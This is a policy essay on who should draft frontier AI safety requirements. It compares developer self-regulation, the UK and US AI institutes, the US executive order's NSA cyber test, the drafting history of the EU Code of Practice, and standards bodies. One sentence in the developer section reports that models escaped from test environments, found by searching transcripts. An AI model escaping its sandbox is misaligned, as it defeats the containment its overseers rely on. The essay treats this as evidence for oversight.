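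Missing expertise in any row can make the requirement flawed. A machine learning engineer who knows little biology might write a quiz about published facts, even though the hard part for a novice is the laboratory work. A biologist might design a realistic laboratory study but test a version of the model that refuses most questions, so the study would measure the model's refusals instead of its ability. A standards professional could then write either flawed test into a clear, enforceable requirement.

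Drafters therefore have to bring these people together. The EU asked independent experts to draft its Code, while standards organizations depend on whoever attends their committees. The simplest alternative is to let developers write the rules, since they already employ people with several of these skills.

### Should developers take the lead?

Developers see models months before anyone else and watch how their own staff use them. When Anthropic wanted to know how often its models had escaped from test environments, it could search hundreds of millions of transcripts. METR, which was reviewing Anthropic, had to rely on what the company gave it. Developers also know which rules are practical. Their engineers can explain, for example, that repeating every test after each change is impractical when the company changes the model every week.

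The obvious objection is that developers profit from lenient rules. Halden earns nothing from Halden-3 until it releases the model, so it has a reason to prefer short tests and high thresholds. Ian Hogarth, while chairing the UK government's AI institute, saw a potential conflict of interest in private companies defining the frontier, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. A House of Lords committee recommended measures against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Regulatory capture is when officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Groupthink can happen even if everyone is honest, because people who trained together and use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

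Developers can also withhold evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's publication. The evidence concerned how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to Byrne's published transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A company may have good reasons to redact, such as hiding details that would help an attacker, but readers can't tell whether those reasons applied here.

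Developers don't always ask for weaker oversight. Burnham said in the same session that people at the leading companies had told him government intervention was needed, and OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the government's testing center more money. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it already meets. It would make sense to require evidence from developers and listen to them about what is feasible, but have someone else decide how much evidence is enough.

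Former employees can help check what the companies say. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes how Byrne's committee began its inquiry in October by hearing from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Such witnesses know how a company works in practice and no longer depend on it for a salary. However, their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of staff.

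### The Frontier Model Forum

Drafters get much of what companies are willing to share about their methods through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its mandate is to identify best practices, support standards development, advance the science of frontier safety and security, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

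The Forum defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately lets companies slightly behind the leaders qualify, because it wants to include more companies with something to contribute. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition keeps up with progress without amendment.

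The Frontier Model Forum's publications are useful because they describe what developers do in practice. *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains how companies go from a threat model to a test, and *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* states plainly how immature the science is. A drafter would learn much less about testing from the companies' public frameworks alone.

But member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board, so it would be surprising if the Forum published a minimum standard that one of its larger members failed. The Forum also concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. It doesn't exclude loss of control, but its stated priorities don't name it, even though loss of control is the area where drafters most need information about models used inside companies.

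The Forum says it does not lobby, but its documents could still influence the law because courts treat industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care required. If the Forum recommends a weak test, a developer that used it will find it easier to defend itself in court. To tell whether the recommended test is weak, a government needs people who can run a better one.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

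The UK has gone furthest in hiring such people. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting top technical staff even though companies pay more. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test, which would help standardize testing.

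AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access has depended on the companies' willingness. In 2024, a Commons committee reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the first AI Safety Summit (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). In May 2026, however, a minister told the Commons that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies, including Anthropic on its Mythos model, before they released their models (Westminster Brief).

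In September, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as the second of its ten gaps. It also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A statute would stop a company from refusing, but it might not have prevented the September episode. An American company would then have faced a British legal duty and a request from its own government to do the opposite, and it might have responded by releasing the model later in Britain.

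An earlier British government planned legislation that, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, was meant to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day. As of November 2026, the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Tony Blair Institute also found that many existing regulators lack technical AI expertise, so they could not easily do AISI's work if AISI lost its staff.

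Governments that want expert staff also have to manage conflicts of interest. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this "a clear conflict of interest". The case doesn't involve AISI, but AISI hires from the same small group of people, and frontier developers can pay most of them more.

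Some requirements depend on safety methods that nobody has invented yet, so neither a well-funded institute nor a better choice of drafters could supply the expertise to write them. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

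### The American center and its three names

In principle, the American institute is in a better position to write standards. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement and standards since 1901. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The loss of "safety" from the name fits a wider change in federal policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

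CAISI receives $10 million a year and has had trouble keeping a director. One lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director has run the center since.

The center has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved in the center's work, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the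 center more attention and money. The evidence for the new arrangement comes from two anonymous sources, but the end of publication is easy to see. It directly hurts people writing standards elsewhere, who can't learn from tests the center doesn't publish.

Publication was limited even before this. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing it would at least make it harder for an administration to close the center or change its purpose.

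In 2024, the researcher Kristina Fort argued that AI safety institutes should help write international standards. She reasoned that they have their own technical experts, a mandate to work with other countries, and the ability to bring together a country's companies and academics from within government. The argument still fits AISI, which wants its work on best practices to inform formal technical standards, but it fits CAISI much less well. Other countries can rely on an institute's evidence only if it has stable leadership and permission to publish, and Fort's three qualifications don't ensure either.

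The EU has the opposite problem from Britain. Its AI Office can order a developer to provide access, but it may have too few staff to use that power well.

### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the US government has given its most important test to a different agency. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order deals with other matters, such as defending federal computer systems and prosecuting cybercrime, but one section sets up a voluntary process for testing models' advanced cyber abilities. If Halden took part, the process would work like this:

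1. Halden asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model".
2. Government testers measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is covered, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency.
4. If it is covered, Halden can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
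5. Halden and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for Halden, and this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license for new models. But the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer might reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined to take part.

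The NSA is a strong candidate to run such a test. It knows how the most capable states break into computer networks. Commercial testers can't fully imitate those methods, and most AI developers have never had to learn them. The choice would be easy to defend if expertise were the only consideration.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order is a little less clear. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark and determine the threshold together, and the NSA director then makes "such a determination", which could mean the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. On any reading, the NSA helps write the test and its director has the final say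 on at least part of the result.

An honest agency could still get this wrong. Suppose a fault in the test software made a dangerous model fail half of the tasks. The people who built the software would be reviewing their own work, and Halden would have no reason to complain about a result it liked. The NSA also has its own interests. It breaks into foreign networks, so it may want early access to a model that is good at this, whether or not the model poses much danger to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review period could give agencies time to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses.

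There are good reasons to keep the test's tasks and some of its results secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores much less meaningful. The tasks might also reveal unfixed software flaws, or show foreign governments which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't know in general terms what level of ability makes a model "covered", how many models the government has tested, or how often repeated tests agree.

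Liu proposes keeping the tasks secret and having the Defense Department choose federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services under FedRAMP. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, because outsiders can't currently tell why one company gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't.

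This would probably catch faulty software, because a second team would examine the test. It would do less about the NSA's interests, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, and the proposed centers already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. The centers would be independent of Halden but only partly independent of the government. An extra assessor would also take time, and 30 days is already short.

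The Congressional Research Service identifies other weaknesses that no assessor could fix. Major developers might not take part, and the agencies have to pay for the work out of existing budgets. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about frontier models also give attackers a new target. The administration was due to settle the definition of a covered model by 1 August. It finalized the framework that month but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether it dealt with these problems.

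### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even perfect experts would have no special right to decide how much risk a requirement should allow. Suppose every specialist agrees that releasing Halden-3 adds between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or an average of 0.1 to 1 extra deaths a year. The model might also speed up medical research and save more lives than that. More research could narrow these ranges, but it can't settle whether Halden may impose this risk on people who never agreed to it, or whether a small chance of 1,000 deaths at once is worse than the same average number of deaths spread over many years.

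The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in its November report that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and that researchers and academics should inform them. It also says that AISI is not a regulator. Ministers see AISI's role similarly. In a written answer in April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described it as building an evidence base on risks to inform government decisions.

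In older industries, public officials already decide how much risk is acceptable. British nuclear regulators, for example, decide what risk of death from a plant is unacceptable, whereas under the EU Code Halden's own executives would make that decision for Halden-3.

Governments have been slow to take over this decision. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the UK government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November, Burnham announced four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and keeping AI a force for good. Independent verification could help with access, since he suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. But none of the four principles indicates how much risk is too much.

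Ministers may have been reluctant partly because nobody could yet show that a model met a numerical limit. Politicians also face pressure to attract investment and may discount dangers that would only appear after the next election. These problems are reasons to make politicians explain their decisions in public, but they don't give a company a better claim to decide.

It is also hard to keep such decisions out of technical work. To show that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, Halden needs about 300 tests in a row without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 460 for 99%. A statistician can't choose between them on technical grounds alone, because the choice depends on how bad it would be to approve a weak safeguard compared with delaying a good one. Choosing the baseline for "marginal risk" involves a similar judgment. Parliament can't vote on every test, so experts will have to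 make many of these choices, but they can write down each one and its consequences so that a minister who disagrees can overrule them.

National governments also face the problem that many of the people at risk live in other countries. A pathogen made with Halden-3's help could spread to countries whose voters had no say in the model's release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. It has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.

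## How was the EU Code drafted, and how can it be updated?

Independent experts wrote the EU Code, rather than companies or officials. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. In 2024 the AI Office appointed the experts and invited companies, academics and civil society to comment. Under the Act, the deadline for the final text was 2 May 2025, about seven months after the opening meeting.

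Four working groups drafted the Code. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three (risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance) wrote the safety chapter. The chairs of those three were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The three groups also had six vice-chairs, including Marta Ziosi, the lead author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests.

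Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They could speak at working group meetings and send written comments on each draft. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs because, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were the "main addressees of the Code". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was released.

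These workshops gave developers an advantage. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) promised that all participants would get the minutes, but a charity that reads the minutes afterwards can't challenge a company's claim while the chairs are listening. There was still a good reason to hold the workshops, since developers know which rules are practical.

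| Text | Published | Comments due | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | — |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | — | — |

The short deadlines also favored large organizations, since a company with a full-time policy team can respond to a long legal draft in two weeks much more easily than a small charity can. The chairs themselves had only three weeks to turn 354 submissions into a second draft, and they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they hadn't yet had time to revise them. The final text came out about ten weeks late.

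### How three provisions changed

The chairs explained what they had changed and why in notes on the second and third drafts. They rarely named organizations, but they often said whether a request came from developers or others.

External evaluation was the most contentious measure, according to interface, a think tank. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), developers would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". Developers objected that there were few evaluators and that the testing might be onerous and unnecessary. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which they would effectively need permission to release a model. Other participants wanted stricter requirements.

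The chairs compromised in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A developer would need outside assessors for a risk only if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. To address the fear of pre-approval, they made the model report due on release day instead of earlier and clarified that developers could disagree with assessors' recommendations.

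The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was stricter. Developers would need outside assessment of every systemic risk they identified, unless the model was similar to or derived from one already shown to be safe, or they could find nobody qualified. Having enough in-house expertise would no longer exempt them. In return, developers would get a grace period until November 2025 and could turn away assessors who wouldn't protect trade secrets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the stricter requirement because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

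*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that external assessment should be optional. It pointed out that a recital of the AI Act allows internal or external testing, and that the science of evaluation was still young. The final Code kept the external assessment requirement, with exceptions, and lengthened the public call for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days.

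The list of compulsory risks got shorter:

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | No separate entry |
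| Large-scale discrimination | Yes | Yes, if illegal | Optional | Not compulsory |

The chairs explained in the third draft that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most capable models. They thought some of the removed risks were serious but better handled by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights, and that one of the Act's recitals names discrimination as an example.

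The chairs had a reasonable argument about discrimination, because a much weaker model can also reject job applicants unfairly. Their point about other laws is less convincing, since it applies to manipulation too. The industry paper called for dropping manipulation from the list on the same grounds, because the Act already prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques. The chairs kept manipulation anyway, so the existence of another law can't have been their only test.

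The security requirement became more specific and then less so. In the first draft, the chairs set no level of protection and asked participants which security standards should apply. After participants asked for more concrete measures, the chairs chose RAND's SL3 for the second draft and encouraged developers who expected attacks from states to aim for SL4 or above. In the final Code, they replaced the RAND level with the Security Goal that each developer writes for itself.

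The minimum is still close to SL3, but the AI Office can no longer point to RAND's list of measures as the benchmark a developer agreed to meet. It is unclear who asked for this change. The chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in their statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), but they don't explain individual changes.

### Did developers water down the Code?

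The Ada Lovelace Institute said the safeguards in the third draft had been "considerably diluted from the first draft", and pointed to the narrower range of risks and weaker whistleblower protections. The chairs' own notes show that they relaxed requirements in several other places.

The Code's second draft would have required developers to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions. From the third draft on, they had to publish only what was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The chairs said this fit the AI Act better, but acknowledged that publication was already common in the industry. A requirement to keep publishing would have added little burden for most developers.

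The second draft also had numerical targets, such as repeating every evaluation relevant to the highest risk tier every six months. The chairs dropped them all in the third draft. Some participants had read the targets as compulsory, which the chairs hadn't intended. The targets would have made the Code easier to check, although some looked arbitrary. One was for half of a developer's licensees to report useful evidence about the most serious risks, which could have rewarded a company for collecting reports nobody needed.

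At least one of the relaxed requirements might have backfired if it had been kept. The first draft required developers to send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the requirement and instead asked developers to explain the reasoning behind their decisions. The AI Office may now see a more polished account than the developer's executives did, but the developer's staff have less reason to avoid writing down bad news.

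Developers still found the Code too burdensome. The industry paper called some provisions "overly complex" and "inflexible", and proposed limiting tests in other languages to those a company claims to support. It also objected to setting qualifications for internal testers, such as a PhD, because nobody had shown that they improve evaluations. This criticism seems fair, since many good security testers have no doctorate.

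Developers won concessions on publication, paperwork and the timing of reports, but they failed to make outside evaluation optional or to remove manipulation from the list of risks. The drafts don't show how much the private workshops mattered, because developers could also make the same arguments in writing.

### Who signed, who refused and why

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the finished Code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. They included most of the leading Western developers.

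Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path", Euronews reported. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Its objections were therefore mostly about matters other than severe risks. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed.

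In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By September, it listed 21, without explaining the difference. None of the eight companies no longer listed is a leading AI developer, so their absence probably makes little difference to severe risks. Many of the remaining signatories don't make models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of the chapter's reach, which depends mainly on about half a dozen companies.

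### Were companies already doing this?

Complaints about the burden would be less convincing if companies already did most of what the Code requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for precedents for each safety and security measure in the third draft. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

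This is decent evidence that the drafters didn't invent most of the measures from nothing. If five competitors describe some version of a practice, another company will find it hard to argue that the idea is unworkable. The study may also help smaller developers by showing how others have worded their commitments.

But a relevant passage may be much weaker than the measure it matches. A company's statement that it "works with external experts" counts as a precedent for outside evaluation, even if the company chooses the experts, limits their access and ignores their advice. The five companies can also differ from one measure to the next, so the study doesn't show that any one company did everything in the draft. The researchers studied what companies had written, not whether the companies had done it, and said they weren't assessing legal compliance.

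Lily Stelling also led the SaferAI study in which the best of 12 company frameworks scored 34%. The two findings are compatible, because many companies can mention a practice without committing to it fully. They also help explain why the Code drew criticism from both sides. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices, which is a weakness if those practices are inadequate. Developers, however, take on a new burden when a flexible practice becomes a commitment that a regulator can check, even if the practice is familiar.

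### How can the Code change?

The chairs recommended three ways to update the Code:

1. **Regular reviews.** The AI Office would organize a thorough review about every two years, with input from independent experts and others.
2. **Guidance.** The AI Office would explain how to comply in light of new developments, without changing the text.
3. **Emergency updates.** In very rare cases, such as an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm, changes could take effect quickly.

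The AI Act lets the AI Office encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code. But the Code is voluntary, and the third draft noted that signatories would have to sign any update. A developer that disliked a stricter version could refuse to sign and try to show compliance with the Act in some other way. This is a particular problem for emergency updates, which the chairs suggested could take effect immediately. An update can't bind a company that hasn't signed it, unless the company agreed to such updates in advance.

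There is no public sign that a revision has begun. In September 2026 the Commission's page on the Code still carried the July 2025 text, with no mention of a review. The first review would be due in July 2027 on the chairs' two-year schedule.

For now, the AI Office influences how companies apply the Code through the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. In March 2026, the taskforce discussed how to forecast dangerous capabilities, including by combining several companies' estimates, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

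In July, the taskforce discussed clauses that let a company go ahead with more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A company that routinely relied on such a clause would now find it harder to claim it had misunderstood the Code.

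Issuing guidance is faster than rewriting the Code, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance. But guidance can only clarify duties already in the text. To add discrimination to the compulsory risks, for instance, the AI Office would need a new version of the Code.

### What counts as the state of the art?

The text can also get stricter without revision as methods improve, because it requires developers to use "state-of-the-art" methods for some of the most important work, including model evaluations and risk modeling. A developer can use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the systemic risk.

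The definition of "state-of-the-art" became much stricter during drafting. In the third draft, a method could qualify if industry consensus reasonably considered it the most up-to-date, or if the AI Office confirmed that it reflected the forefront of research and practice. Under that wording, developers could have kept the standard low by agreeing that a weak test was good enough. The final definition, which METR (2025) quotes, refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

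However, neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which methods are state of the art. In April 2026, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They argue that the wider community of experts, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, should determine the state of the art through scientific debate. Anyone could propose a better method, but they would need good evidence for it, such as peer review or an independent team's reproduction of the results.

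A method would have to meet three criteria:

- **Availability:** developers can actually use it, even if some details stay secret for security reasons.
- **Proportionality:** it strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where risks are high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts can examine the evidence that it works.

Suppose a university team finds that brief extra training on solved laboratory problems brings out more of a model's knowledge of biology, raising its score on a difficult test from 40% to 60%. Halden has been using only carefully written prompts, and its upper risk tier begins at 55%. The choice of method could therefore decide whether Halden-3 needs stronger safeguards.

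Halden can use the method because it has the weights and engineers who know how to train a model. The team might not publish the laboratory problems in case they help a terrorist, but it could share them securely with developers. If the extra training takes two weeks and costs $300,000, or 0.015% of Halden's annual revenue, it also looks proportionate, since it would show that the model is in a more dangerous tier. The benefit would be much smaller for a model that scored 5% before the extra training and 7% after it.

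The method isn't yet verifiable enough if only one team has tried it on one model. A second team should first reproduce the result on a different model and check that the training reveals existing ability rather than teaching the model new biology. If that worked, the AI Office could declare the method state of the art, with help from the Scientific Panel, its group of expert advisers.

Proportionality is the hardest of the three criteria to apply. If the method cost $30 million and delayed release by four months, experts could estimate how many errors it would prevent, but they would also have to decide whether preventing them is worth the money and delay, which is partly a political judgment. Outside experts may underestimate the burden because they don't pay for the tests they recommend, while developers tend to exaggerate it.

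Ziosi, a co-author of the proposal, also helped write the Code as a vice-chair. She therefore understands the problem unusually well, but she is not an outside judge of the Code's approach.

### Can a developer comply with a moving duty?

Developers can reasonably object that they need to know what the law requires before they spend months testing a model. Halden plans to release Halden-3 on 1 March 2027 and give testers the model a month earlier. If the university team publishes its method on 20 February, Halden can't tell whether it has to repeat its biology tests. Cautious companies might delay a release for a method that turns out to be flawed, and others might dismiss every new method as unproven.

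Removing the phrase from the Code wouldn't solve this problem, because Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers to evaluate models with standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Meta has the same duty even though it refused to sign the Code. Courts also apply standards that change over time when they decide whether someone took reasonable care, and companies in other industries cope with this.

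The best answer is to make changes easier to follow. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same proposal, recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. It also recommends secure channels for researchers to submit evidence. The register would be most useful if each entry had a start date. Halden would then know that a method added on 20 February applied only to assessments beginning in, say, April or later, unless an urgent danger justified an exception.

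A register could also become outdated if the AI Office lacked the staff to update it, and could then give developers an official reason to use old tests. Developers might also treat it as a complete list and ignore better methods that the AI Office hadn't reviewed. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs warned that the AI Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a separate unit for this.

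## How do standards organizations write a technical standard, and can they keep up?

Drafting the EU Code took a little over nine months from the opening meeting. ISO and IEC standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. The procedure is much the same for AI as for shipping containers, and much of the time goes into getting many countries to agree.

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are countries rather than companies, and a national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States, represents each one. In 2025, SC 42 had 45 participating members, which must vote, and 25 observers.

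### From proposal to publication

Suppose Halden develops a good test of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work and wants to turn it into an international standard. Halden can't vote in SC 42, so it persuades its national body to propose the project.

1. **Proposal.** The members vote, usually over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and at least five promise to supply experts.
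2. **Working draft.** A working group writes the text. National bodies nominate its experts, who contribute as individuals rather than as delegates.
3. **Committee draft.** Member countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and the group revises the text until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
4. **Enquiry draft.** The countries vote over 12 weeks. Many national bodies also collect comments from the public.
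5. **Final draft.** If the enquiry led to technical changes, the countries vote again over eight weeks.
6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies.
7. **Review.** At least every five years, the members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

These comment and voting periods add up to 40 weeks, so the full procedure would take most of a year even if drafting took no time. The five-year review is also slow. A testing standard published in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would only now be due for its first compulsory review.

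ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. If Halden's rivals dislike its test, the working group has to hear their objections and try to resolve them, but a single company that keeps objecting can't stop the project.

A minority of countries can block a draft. An enquiry draft passes only if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If all 45 participating members vote and nobody else does, 12 countries can block the draft. Abstentions don't count, so if 15 of the 45 abstain, eight countries can block it. Members from the Global South often abstain, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, which gives richer countries even more influence.

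National bodies pay dues to ISO and IEC, and experts or their employers usually pay for their own time and travel. Some national bodies also charge participants. The biggest burden is time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. A multinational can also place experts on several national committees and so influence several countries' votes.

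But OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi explain that internet companies needed common standards for their products to connect, while a chatbot works without them. A committee could therefore have many industry members and still lack people who have trained a frontier model.

### INCITS 594, a standard for frontier AI

A project in the United States may bring in some of those people. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write INCITS 594, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS is an ANSI-accredited committee for information technology standards, and its members are organizations with one vote each.

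The standard will cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and every stage of risk management. ANSI gave advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of the risks. It did not mention loss of control, though the drafters could still include it.

ANSI named no formal sponsor, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is clearly involved. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement, and ANSI chose him to moderate a session on it in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The developers' involvement should make the standard more realistic, but it also makes it important for people with no stake in the companies to take part.

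The announcement was a call for participants, so the project was at or near the start of drafting. By early December there was no public draft or ballot. If INCITS works at ISO's usual pace, it will finish between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. INCITS also organizes American participation in SC 42, so the United States could later propose the text as an international standard.

### Europe's missed deadlines

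Europe shows what can happen when a law depends on standards that nobody has written yet. In 2021, the European organizations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose main job is to write harmonised standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Frontier models come under different rules.

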